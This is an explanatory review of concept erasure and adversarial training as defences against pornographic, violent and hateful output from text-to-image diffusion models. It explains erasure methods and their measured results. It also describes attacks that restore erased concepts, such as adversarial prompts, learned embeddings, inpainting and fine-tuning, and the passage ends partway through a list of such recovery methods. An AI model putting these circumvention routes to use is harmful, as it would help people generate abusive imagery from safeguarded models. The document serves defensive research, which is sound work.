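# Adversarial training and machine unlearning as defences against harmful images from text-to-image diffusion models

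## What are the two defences, and what do they defend against?

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, is the most widely studied because its developers published its trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download, run and change. These models can produce pornography, gore and hateful imagery, sometimes for users who didn't ask for it.

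Both defences change the model itself. Machine unlearning, which researchers on image models usually call concept erasure, alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, without retraining it from scratch. Adversarial training generates new attacks on the model at each training step and updates the model to resist them. The two overlap, because most adversarial training of image models is unlearning with these attacks added to the training.

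### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide Stable Diffusion into three parts: an image autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoiser. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and expands a latent back into a picture. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion takes this encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The denoiser starts from a latent full of random noise and removes some of the noise at each step, guided by the encoded prompt, until the latent is clean and the autoencoder can expand it into a picture. Stable Diffusion works on latents to save computation. Training a powerful model directly on pixels often takes hundreds of GPU days, according to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis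 with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

To train the denoiser, developers take the latent z₀ of a real picture, pick a step t, and mix in random noise ε:

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ sets the mixture. Near 1 the picture is almost intact, and near 0 almost nothing but noise remains. The denoiser receives the noisy latent, the step and the encoded caption c, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction,

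‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, c, t)‖²

averaged over many pictures, steps and draws of noise, where θ stands for the denoiser's weights. Nothing in this objective separates a landscape from a murder scene. The caption enters through cross-attention, a type of layer in which each region of the image draws on the words most relevant to it, and many erasure methods edit exactly these layers.

A denoiser trained this way follows prompts only loosely, and classifier-free guidance is the usual remedy. During training, developers drop the caption from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the software computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

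ε̃ = ε_θ(zₜ, ∅, t) + w · [ε_θ(zₜ, c, t) − ε_θ(zₜ, ∅, t)]

Here ∅ is the empty prompt. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt moves the image at this step, and the guidance scale w sets how strongly. With w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction, but users normally choose a larger value, up to about 20. The bracketed term also matters for safety, because software that can compute the direction towards nudity can also push the opposite way, as one steering method and one of the best-known erasure objectives do.

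The newer models Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, both tested in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), replace the older U-Net denoiser with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. They are also trained by flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel between noise and picture instead of the noise itself. Much of the evidence on the two defences still comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses a U-Net.

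### What harmful generation covers, and why models learn it

The definition that most of this research borrows is broad. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, count an image as inappropriate when it "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". They sort such images into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They add that the boundary shifts between cultures and over time. Later work often narrows the field. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a benchmark of 13 defences, test nudity, violence and horror, and deliberately leave out politically and legally sensitive topics because these are hard to detect and label reliably. ("NSFW" is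 internet shorthand for "not safe for work".)

Models learn to make such images because their training data, scraped from the web, contains them. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on a subset of LAION-5B, a public collection of image links and captions. The English portion of LAION-5B alone holds over 2.32 billion pairs. LAION's creators tagged images they suspected of being inappropriate but left them in, partly so that researchers could study them, and Stable Diffusion's developers also kept them.

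Schramowski and colleagues found explicit nudity in 90% of the 100 images in the dataset closest to the phrase "japanese body", compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. They then used the same kind of two-word prompt to generate 100 images for each country with Stable Diffusion. More than 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. The prompt does not ask for nudity, so the association must come from training.

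### How researchers measure harm and damage

The same team built the field's standard test, the Inappropriate Image Prompts set, or I2P. They searched Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion images with their prompts, for 26 keywords and phrases. They collected the prompts from up to 250 top results for each, and had 4,703 after removing duplicates. Ordinary users wrote these prompts to get pictures they wanted, not to defeat a defence. I2P therefore measures how often a model produces inappropriate images in normal use, and a good score is weak evidence that the model resists attack.

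With its safety measures off, 39% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts were inappropriate. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. These figures come from two automatic detectors. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, and Q16 flags a wider range of objectionable content. Schramowski and colleagues concede that Q16 tends to flag harmless pictures, but the total still looks about right. When Chen and colleagues had three people label one image per I2P prompt, the majority vote marked 41% as unsafe, though the labels followed Chen and colleagues' own three themes.

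Individual detectors warrant more caution. In the same benchmark, NudeNet matched the human nudity labels 81.8% of the time, but the annotators found nudity in only 16% of the images, so a detector that flagged nothing would have matched them about 84% of the time. Accuracy is a poor measure when the target is rare, but the figure is still a reason not to read much into small differences between defences scored by NudeNet alone. For their main results, Chen and colleagues instead used a model that answers yes-or-no questions about an image.

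With a prompt set and a detector, researchers can compute the erasure proportion (EP), the fall in the number of unsafe images relative to the original model:

EP = (N_original − N_defended) / N_original

If the original model produces 1,000 unsafe images and the defended model produces 300 on the same prompts, EP is 70%. EP is negative if the defended model produces more unsafe images than the original.

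A model that produced a grey square for every prompt would score a perfect EP, so papers also report how the defence affects harmless images. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures the distance between a large group of generated images and a large group of real ones; lower is better. CLIP score uses the CLIP network to rate how well an image matches its prompt; higher is better. Papers usually compute both using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

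FID and CLIP scores are comparable only within a single paper. For undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, Schramowski and colleagues report an FID of 14.43, while *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 16.7. CLIP scores near 0.3 in the second paper correspond to scores near 25 in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

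### The defences that leave a finished model alone

Developers have other options. They can clean the training data, check prompts before generation, check pictures afterwards, or steer the process while it runs.

Filtering the training data addresses the cause of unsafe images, but it requires training again from scratch, and the results are mixed. Stability AI used a classifier to filter out unsafe images before training Stable Diffusion 2.1. Chen and colleagues found an overall EP of only 2.16% for that model compared with version 1.4, and on one small set of explicit prompts it produced about 14% more unsafe images than its predecessor. These results don't isolate the effect of filtering, because the second generation of Stable Diffusion also has a different text encoder, whose training data was not filtered in this way. Schramowski and colleagues found less nudity bias in version 2.0,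 but their own steering method reduced it more on the older model.

Checking prompts for bad words fails because the words predict the picture badly. Software that scores text for toxicity rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic. Toxic prompts also often produce safe images. A set of 500 prompts from the message board 4chan, all with very high toxicity scores, gave the fewest unsafe images of the four sets that Chen and colleagues labelled, because many of the prompts were opinions with little in them to draw.

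Checking each generated image works better when the model runs on a company's own servers. Stable Diffusion ships with a checker that withholds images it classes as explicit, but Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's image generator produced images the checker would have blocked, apparently without any restriction.

Steering is the strongest of these alternatives. Safe Latent Diffusion (Schramowski and colleagues) computes a third noise prediction for a written list of unwanted concepts and subtracts it wherever the prompt would move the image toward them. At its strongest setting, it cut the share of inappropriate I2P images from 39% to 9%. It also had the highest overall EP of the 13 methods in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, at 91.8%, while the best method that changes the weights scored 70.6%.

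One reason to alter the model itself is that steering rules and picture checkers are code that runs alongside the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can run them without that code. Chen and colleagues conclude that such methods may be unsuitable for open-source release. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced the widely used erasure method ESD, argues that once the concept is gone from the weights, developers need no filter on the output and can distribute the parameters safely. Distribution is safe only if nobody can bring the concept back, and much of the later research tests whether anyone can.

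### Two changes to the model, three cases to compare

*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reserves "unlearning" for the stricter sense of removing the influence of particular training examples, for instance when someone invokes a legal right to have their data deleted. Concept erasure aims to change what a model can draw, whichever examples taught it. Many papers on image models, including that of Zhang and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably. This looser usage is convenient, but the offending training images may still have left traces in a model after a concept is erased.

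Adversarial training comes from image classification, where tiny changes to a photograph could make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers responded by treating training as a repeated game in which an attacker looks for an input that fools the current model and a defender then adjusts the model. Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to image generation in a method called AdvUnlearn. Its attacker searches for altered prompts that make a model produce a concept previously erased from it, and its defender runs an erasure step against those prompts. Kim and Qi list R.A.C.E., Receler and RECE as other methods that combine erasure with adversarial training.

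That leaves three cases worth comparing:

- Plain unlearning. The trainer names a target concept, and often an anchor concept (the harmless thing to produce in its place), and adjusts the weights. No attack plays any part.
- Fine-tuning on known attack prompts. The trainer collects adversarial prompts beforehand and teaches the model to respond safely to that fixed list. Some related methods retrain the text encoder on ready-made pairs of unsafe and safe prompts.
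- Unlearning with attacks generated during training, as in AdvUnlearn. The attacks change as the model changes.

The last two both show the model hostile prompts, but a fixed list covers only the weaknesses of whichever model its collectors attacked. Once fine-tuning has fixed those weaknesses, further training on the list adds nothing, while an attacker in the training loop keeps searching for new ones.

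### Four kinds of attack

Security researchers commonly sort attacks by what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) separates white-box attacks, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, from black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only its output. When judging a defence, it also helps to ask which part of the system the attacker alters. The named examples below come from the survey by Kim and Qi.

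| What the attacker alters | Access needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the prompt | A prompt box, though some methods need the model's internals to find the words | Ring-A-Bell (no access to the denoiser), UnlearnDiffAtk (access to the denoiser) |
| The numerical representation of a word (a learned-embedding attack) | The model's internals | Circumventing Concept Erasure |
| The starting noise, or an image supplied for editing | Control of the generation software, or a service that accepts images | MMA-Diffusion, which covers image editing as well as prompts |
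| The weights | A downloadable copy of the model | Fine-tuning that teaches the concept again |

In the first row, an attacker may need full access to a model to find an adversarial prompt, but can then use it without that access because the prompt is text that can be typed into any service. How often such a prompt works on other models has to be tested by experiment. The attacker in the last row has the most freedom, and defences aimed at prompts do not directly address this case. Kim and Qi mention one method built for it, IMMA, which alters the weights in advance to make unauthorised fine-tuning less effective.

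The usual score for all of these is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that yield the unwanted content, so a lower ASR means a stronger defence. Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 when they attacked it for nudity with UnlearnDiffAtk. An ASR means little without the FID. The same team dropped two erasure methods from its nudity comparison because their FIDs were above 100, which indicates badly damaged images. Chen and colleagues instead score robustness by EP, on 501 prompts generated with Ring-A-Bell, and a higher EP means a stronger defence.

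## How does unlearning remove a concept from an image model?

The main attraction of unlearning is that it takes much less computation than retraining. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *MACE* that retraining Stable Diffusion on cleaned data would take more than 150,000 GPU-hours, whereas some unlearning methods take minutes.

The developer has to supply something that identifies the concept, decide what the model should draw instead, and choose which weights to change. Six methods from 2023 and 2024 show the main options.

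| Method | What the developer supplies | What training does to the target concept |
|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), 2023 | The concept's name | Steers the model away from it |
| Concept ablation, 2023 | The concept's name, an anchor concept and some anchor prompts | Makes the model draw the anchor |
| Unified Concept Editing (UCE), 2023 | A list of concepts to edit, a replacement for each, and usually a list to preserve | Makes the name act like its replacement |
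| SalUn, 2023 | Images to forget and images to retain | Retrains only the weights most tied to the images to forget |
| MACE, 2024 | The concept's name and a generic replacement (the model generates the images) | Stops the image from responding to the name |
| Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), 2024 | Prompts from which the model generates pairs of unsafe and safe images | Makes the model favour the safe image in each pair |

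Newer methods have built on all the main ideas behind these, but these are still the standard for comparison. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD, concept ablation and UCE as baselines.

### ESD: training away from a word

For nudity, the developers of ESD supplied the single word "nudity" and no images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* describes a procedure that uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. At each step:

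1. The copy in training starts to draw the concept from random noise and stops partway, which gives a noisy latent zₜ.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in zₜ twice, once with the prompt c ("nudity") and once with the empty prompt ∅.
3. The software combines the two predictions into a target.
4. The trainer adjusts the other copy so that its own prediction for "nudity" moves closer to that target.

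The target is

target = ε_old(zₜ, ∅, t) − η · [ε_old(zₜ, c, t) − ε_old(zₜ, ∅, t)]

where ε_old is the frozen model's prediction. The first term is what the model would do with no prompt at all. The bracket is the direction in which the word "nudity" moves the image, the same direction that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. The factor η sets how far to go the opposite way.

Suppose that for one number in the latent the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the conditional prediction is 0.5, a difference of 0.3. With η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and with η = 3 it is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. With η = 0 the target would be 0.2, so "nudity" would have the same effect as an empty prompt. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD in roughly this last way, as remapping the concept to a blank, but the published method moves the target past the blank, further from the concept.

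The formula has a probabilistic basis. ESD's developers wanted a model in which each image x becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to x removes the constant P(c) and leaves the gradient of log P(x) minus η times the difference between the conditional and unconditional gradients. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient, which gives the target above.

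Guidance then amplifies the edit when the model generates an image. In the example, with a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's final prediction for "nudity" is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If fine-tuning leaves the unconditional prediction at 0.2, the edited model's final prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05.

The choice of which layers to train determines how far the change spreads. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, so its effect depends largely on the concept's name appearing in the prompt. This makes it suitable for erasing an artist's style. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the denoiser, which shape the image regardless of the prompt. When the developers erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles also lost some of their features. They chose ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce nudity contain no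 mention of it.

On the I2P prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and ESD-u produced 134, or 83% fewer. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI trained on filtered data, produced 417. Raising η removed more nudity but also did more damage to the model's ability to draw other things. ESD's developers measured this damage by generating pictures of ten kinds of object and checking how often an image classifier still recognised them.

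| η | Fall in nudity | Fall in accuracy on harmless objects | FID (original model: 14.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | not given |

The last nine points of erasure harmed image quality far more than the first 83. The slightly better FID at η = 1, which the developers suggest reflects the absence of nudity in COCO, does not mean that erasure improves a model.

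Whole objects were harder to erase. Erasing each of ten object classes in turn cut the classifier's accuracy on the erased class from 78.2% to 12.6%, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. After "church" was erased, the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images, and the model had mainly lost the crosses. A word is therefore an easy but imprecise way to specify a concept, because the developer doesn't control which visual features are removed with it.

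Later researchers focused on that imprecision. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other images. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring concepts related to the named target. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), two adversarial methods, AdvUnlearn and Receler, build on ESD by adding hostile prompts and a term that protects other concepts.

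The original version of ESD was also designed for older models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a paper on offensive text inside generated images, calls it fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model uses a different noise schedule.

### Concept ablation: drawing something else instead

ESD trains the model to avoid a concept but doesn't specify what to draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the developer chooses the replacement. The paper's running example replaces the target concept "Grumpy Cat", a famous internet cat, with the anchor concept "cat". The anchor should be a broader category than the target or something similar to it.

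"Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" first tests running training backwards, so that the model gets worse at denoising pictures of the target concept, such as Grumpy Cat. The model gradually produced noise, and related concepts deteriorated too. The paper's own method instead builds a small dataset from the model's output. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts that contain a broader "anchor" concept, such as "photo of a cat", and the original model generates 1,000 images from them. Software then swaps the target's name into each prompt, which pairs "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with a picture of some other cat.

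There are two ways to train on this data. The noise-based version uses the ordinary diffusion objective on the mismatched pairs, so the model learns that "Grumpy Cat" is a caption for ordinary cats. The model-based version adds noise to the cat picture and reduces the gap between two predictions from the same network:

‖ε_new(zₜ, anchor prompt, t) − ε_new(zₜ, target prompt, t)‖

The first prediction stays fixed, and training changes only the second. If the network predicts 0.3 for "cat" and 0.5 for "Grumpy Cat", training pulls the 0.5 towards 0.3. ESD would have pushed it away from 0.5 without a set target. The model-based version trained faster and did less harm to related concepts, so Kumari and colleagues used it from then on. They also added ordinary training on the anchor images, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise damage both concepts.

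The process takes about five minutes per concept. It needs no unsafe images, because every training picture shows the anchor. Kumari and colleagues tested it on characters, artistic styles and memorised images, which are training pictures that a model reproduces almost exactly. For eight prompts known to cause memorisation, the share of near-copies fell from an average of 60.1% to 0.3%. They did not test nudity, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method handles a concept that appears in many forms and under many names.

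They also found that changing only the numerical representation of the target's name removed the concept for prompts with the exact name, but small spelling mistakes brought it back. Changing the cross-attention layers held up better against misspellings. After they ablated Van Gogh, a prompt for a "starry night painting" still produced his picture. They could remove it by ablating that phrase too, but only once they had noticed the problem. They note that their method doesn't stop someone with the weights from teaching the model the concept again.

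*All but One* found that anchor mapping also affects nearby concepts. CUIG-GradProj, a 2026 method used as a baseline in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, tries to limit such side effects by adding a term to concept ablation that uses 200 auxiliary prompts to restrict how the weights can change.

### Unified Concept Editing: solving for the weights

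Both methods described so far train the model in many small steps. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) calculate the new weights in a single step that takes under a minute.

The method works on two matrices in each cross-attention layer. The text encoder turns each word into an embedding c, a list of numbers. One matrix turns c into a key, which determines which parts of the image the word affects, and the other turns c into a value, which determines what the word adds there. An exact solution is possible because both steps are matrix multiplications.

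The developer supplies a list E of concepts to edit, with a replacement for each, and a list P of concepts to preserve. UCE then finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ over E of ‖W·cᵢ − W_old·cᵢ*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

Here W_old is the original matrix, cᵢ is the embedding of a concept to edit, cᵢ* is the embedding of its replacement, and cⱼ is the embedding of a concept to preserve. The first sum asks the new matrix to treat each edited concept as the old matrix treated its replacement. The second asks it to treat the preserved concepts as before. For an artist's name the replacement might be "art", and for "nudity" Gandikota and colleagues used the empty prompt. This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a straight line through points, and its solution is

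W = (Σ_E W_old·cᵢ*·cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old·cⱼ·cⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢ·cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ·cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A one-number example shows where side effects come from. Suppose W_old = 2, the target's embedding is 1, and its replacement gives an output of 0. A concept to preserve has an embedding of 0.5, so its output is 1. The formula gives W = (0 + 2 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. The target's output falls from 2 to 0.4, so it is not completely erased, while the preserved concept's output falls from 1 to 0.2. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, so a matrix can change its output for one direction and leave perpendicular directions alone. The conflict remains for concepts whose embeddings point in similar directions, and the preserve list helps only with concepts the developer thought to include.

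In the same test on the I2P prompts, UCE reduced nudity by 49% and ESD-u by 64%. Gandikota and colleagues expected this gap because UCE edits only the cross-attention layers. The original ESD paper had reported an 83% reduction for ESD-u on the same prompts. Different random seeds, sampling settings or detector thresholds could explain why the two ESD-u results differ.

UCE affected harmless images less than ESD-u did. Its CLIP score was 31.26, against 31.32 for the original model and 30.45 for ESD-u. LPIPS measures how different two images look, and was computed between the original and edited models' images for the same prompt and starting noise. It was 0.12 for UCE and 0.23 for ESD-u.

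UCE can edit many concepts together because a single calculation handles the whole list. Gandikota and colleagues also used it to moderate a set of concepts from I2P, including hate, harassment, weapons and drug use. To test its limits, they erased artists. With 100 artists erased, FID was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49. With 500 erased, FID was 72.40 and the CLIP score had dropped from 31.32 to 21.06, so the model was no longer much use.

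Several later methods extend this approach. According to Kim and Qi, EMCID, which combines training with closed-form edits, can make more than 1,000 changes at once. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the calculation several times and produces matrices with many zero entries. RECE alternates between the calculation and a search for an embedding that brings the concept back.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes UCE among its baselines because the method suits any model whose cross-attention uses linear projections.

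### MACE: cutting the link between a word and a region

MACE (Lu and colleagues) starts from the problem that editing only the target's name leaves traces of it in the embeddings of the other words, because the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

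MACE therefore begins with a least-squares edit much like UCE's, but this one changes how the model treats the words around the target. If the target is "airplane" and the generic replacement is "sky", the other words in an airplane prompt should produce the keys and values they would have produced in the same prompt with "sky" instead. The edit leaves the target's own keys unchanged at this stage, to avoid harming other concepts that use the same word.

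The second stage deals with the target itself. The original model generates eight pictures of the concept, and a separate segmentation tool marks the region of each picture that shows it. Training then reduces the attention that this region pays to the target's name:

Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

A is the attention map, which records how strongly each part of the image responds to the word, and M is the mask, which is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so attention outside the region doesn't count. An earlier method, Forget-Me-Not, also pushed these attention scores towards zero and, as *EMMA* notes, needed no replacement concept.

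MACE stores the change for each concept in a LoRA, a small add-on to a weight matrix formed by multiplying two thin matrices. It also concentrates training on the later steps of generation, when little noise remains. Early steps determine the general outline of a picture, such as whether there is a face, and later steps determine whose face it is. Altering the early steps to erase the actor Paul Walker could damage pictures of other people named Paul.

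A final calculation merges all the LoRAs into one set of weights, chosen to reproduce each LoRA's effect on its own concept and to behave like the original weights on everything else. Averaging the LoRAs instead made them interfere with each other. Lu and colleagues report erasing 100 concepts with the merged weights, with better results than earlier methods on objects, celebrities, explicit content and artistic styles.

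The developer supplies only words, but the model must generate eight images of each concept, which means unsafe images when the concept is nudity. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes training a separate LoRA for each concept as computationally expensive. It also rules out MACE for autoregressive image generators, which build an image piece by piece and have no denoising steps.

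### SalUn: finding the weights to change

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came from the other tradition of unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples. The researchers first tested that tradition's standard methods on a small diffusion model trained on ten kinds of object, trying to make it forget airplanes. Running training backwards and training on wrong labels both damaged the other nine classes. After two gentler methods, the model could still generate airplanes.

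They proposed changing only the weights that matter most for the unwanted images. The software computes the model's ordinary training loss on the images to forget, and then the gradient of that loss, which shows how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Weights whose gradient is at least as large as the median, in absolute value, are free to change. The other half stay frozen. Training then minimises

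‖ε(xₜ, c′) − ε(xₜ, c)‖² + β · (ordinary training loss on the images to retain)

where xₜ is a noisy image of the unwanted concept c, and c′ is a different concept. The first term makes the model treat the unwanted concept like the other one, much as concept ablation does. The second preserves everything else, with β setting its importance. The choice of weights matters: when Fan and colleagues froze a random half instead, the model produced noisy images and did worse on the other classes.

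SalUn needs more data than the word-based methods, because the developer must have images that show the concept and images that don't. On I2P, it produced fewer images of exposed body parts than ESD or Forget-Me-Not in every NudeNet category, and its lead over ESD was clearest for male and female breasts.

On ten object classes, SalUn removed the target in 99.82% of images on average, against 99.40% for ESD and 42.54% for Forget-Me-Not. ESD's developers had reported a much worse result on the same classes, with the erased object still appearing in 12.6% of images, so a rerun by another team can apparently raise a baseline's score as well as lower it. SalUn's lead on I2P is evidence only about normal use.

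### DUO: learning from pairs of pictures

Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, argue that methods which work through the prompt will always let some nude images through, because there are too many ways to refer to nudity. A model that no longer links the word "nudity" to naked bodies can still contain the visual features needed to draw one. They propose removing those features themselves, whatever the prompt.

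A single unsafe picture is a poor guide for this. If the picture shows a naked woman in a forest, training the model to avoid it could also damage its ability to draw women and forests. DUO therefore uses pairs of pictures that differ only in the unwanted feature. Simply changing the prompt from "naked" to "dressed" produces a different picture altogether, so Park and colleagues used SDEdit, an existing technique for altering an image with a diffusion model:

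1. The original model generates an unsafe picture from the prompt "naked".
2. The software adds noise to it, up to three quarters of the full noise schedule. This destroys the details but keeps the rough composition.
3. The model removes the noise again, with guidance towards "dressed" and away from "naked".

The software pairs each nude picture with a clothed version of much the same scene. NudeNet checks both pictures, and the software generates new ones if the first contains no nudity or the second does. Park and colleagues made 256 pictures to unlearn nudity and found that 64 pairs would have been enough. The developer writes two prompts and doesn't have to collect any images, but the model must already be able to draw the unsafe concept.

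The training method, direct preference optimisation, comes from language models, where developers use it to make a model favour the better of two answers. Here the safe picture x⁺ is the better answer and the unsafe picture x⁻ is the worse one. For each, the software compares how well the model in training and the frozen original remove the noise:

d⁺ = ‖ε − ε_new(xₜ⁺)‖² − ‖ε − ε_old(xₜ⁺)‖²

d⁻ = ‖ε − ε_new(xₜ⁻)‖² − ‖ε − ε_old(xₜ⁻)‖²

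A negative d⁺ means that the new model handles the safe picture better than the original did. A positive d⁻ means that it handles the unsafe picture worse. Training minimises

−log σ(−β · (d⁺ − d⁻)) + λ · ‖ε_old(x_T) − ε_new(x_T)‖²

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, so d⁺ and d⁻ are both 0, σ is 0.5 and the first term is 0.69. Suppose that after some training d⁺ = −0.01 and d⁻ = 0.02. With β = 100 the sigmoid receives 100 × 0.03 = 3 and returns about 0.95, and the first term falls to 0.05. With β = 500 the loss reaches the same 0.05 after a change only a fifth as large. A larger β thus makes training lose interest sooner and keeps the model nearer to the original, while a smaller β erases more. As β approaches 0 the method turns into simple training towards the safe pictures and away from the unsafe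 ones, and image quality suffers.

The second term makes the new model's output match the original's on pure noise, x_T. Because x_T contains no trace of any picture, this shouldn't interfere with the erasure. Without the term, at low values of β, the model's pictures for everyday captions became unrecognisable. Park and colleagues also left the cross-attention layers unchanged to keep the erasure independent of the prompt.

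The DUO paper measures robustness by the defence success rate, the share of attack attempts that yield no unsafe image. For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DUO's rate was nearly 90% against 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, 200 from SneakyPrompt, and Concept Inversion, the learned-embedding attack from *Circumventing Concept Erasure*. With UnlearnDiffAtk added to the tests, DUO also offered a better trade-off between safety and image preservation than ESD, UCE and another method, SPM.

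Some of the four attacks are more informative than others. The Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt tests used ready-made prompts from the attacks' creators, which nobody had tuned against DUO. Concept Inversion does adapt to the defended model, and DUO needed a stronger setting to stop it (β = 250, against 500 for the other two). Even then, the model often produced completely corrupted images. These count as successful defences because they contain no nudity, but they are not safe pictures of a clothed person.

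The cost to ordinary images was small. FID was 13.65 at β = 500 and 13.59 at β = 250, compared with 13.52 for the original model and 14.07 for ESD. The CLIP score at β = 250 was 30.84, compared with 30.95 for the original. (The paper gives 19.88 for the milder setting, probably a misprint, as a milder edit should not do far more damage.)

Violence was harder to remove than nudity. Park and colleagues had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train a LoRA for each and merge the four. Attacks still succeeded more often than for nudity, and the balance was more delicate, with an FID of 13.37 at β = 1,000 but 18.28 at β = 500. They attribute this to violence being more abstract and complex. The method learns from pictures, so it needs pictures that represent the concept well, and four short prompts about men bleeding, suffering or holding guns and about horror cover only part of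 what people mean by violence.

Park and colleagues warn that DUO may affect harmless things that look very similar to the target, and that new attacks may still bypass it. They recommend combining it with other safeguards and, for open models, applying it before release.

DUO also worked on the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3, where FID improved slightly, from 21.83 to 21.26 at β = 500. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies a related idea to newer models trained by flow matching, and treats erasure as reward maximisation.

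## Why can an unlearned concept come back?

ESD, concept ablation and UCE all change how the denoiser responds to particular words. But the denoiser also starts from a grid of random noise, makes a prediction with no prompt at every step, and can continue from a half-finished picture. If the model can still draw the concept, any of these can bring it back without any change to the weights.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

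Erasure is usually tested by asking the edited model for the concept and checking whether it appears. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Kevin Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is gibberish such as "asdf hjasfk". So if an edited model draws something else when asked for a dog, the prompt no longer leads to dogs, but the model may still be able to draw one.

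They propose two accounts of what erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt and leaves the underlying ability in place. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x) is the probability that the model produces image x with no prompt, and P(c | x) is how strongly it associates that image with the prompt c. Avoidance changes P(c | x) but leaves P(x) largely unchanged, so some other input can still produce the dog pictures. Removal lowers P(x). ESD's objective trains only the prediction for the concept's name, so one would expect it to lead to avoidance.

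Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. The methods were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE, gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the model's error on the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them.

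They then tried to recover the concept in several ways:

- **Learned embeddings.** Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a model a new word from example pictures, finds a numerical representation that makes the edited model draw the concept.
- **Visual context.** The edited model fills in a masked part of a picture of the concept, or finishes a picture that the original model began.
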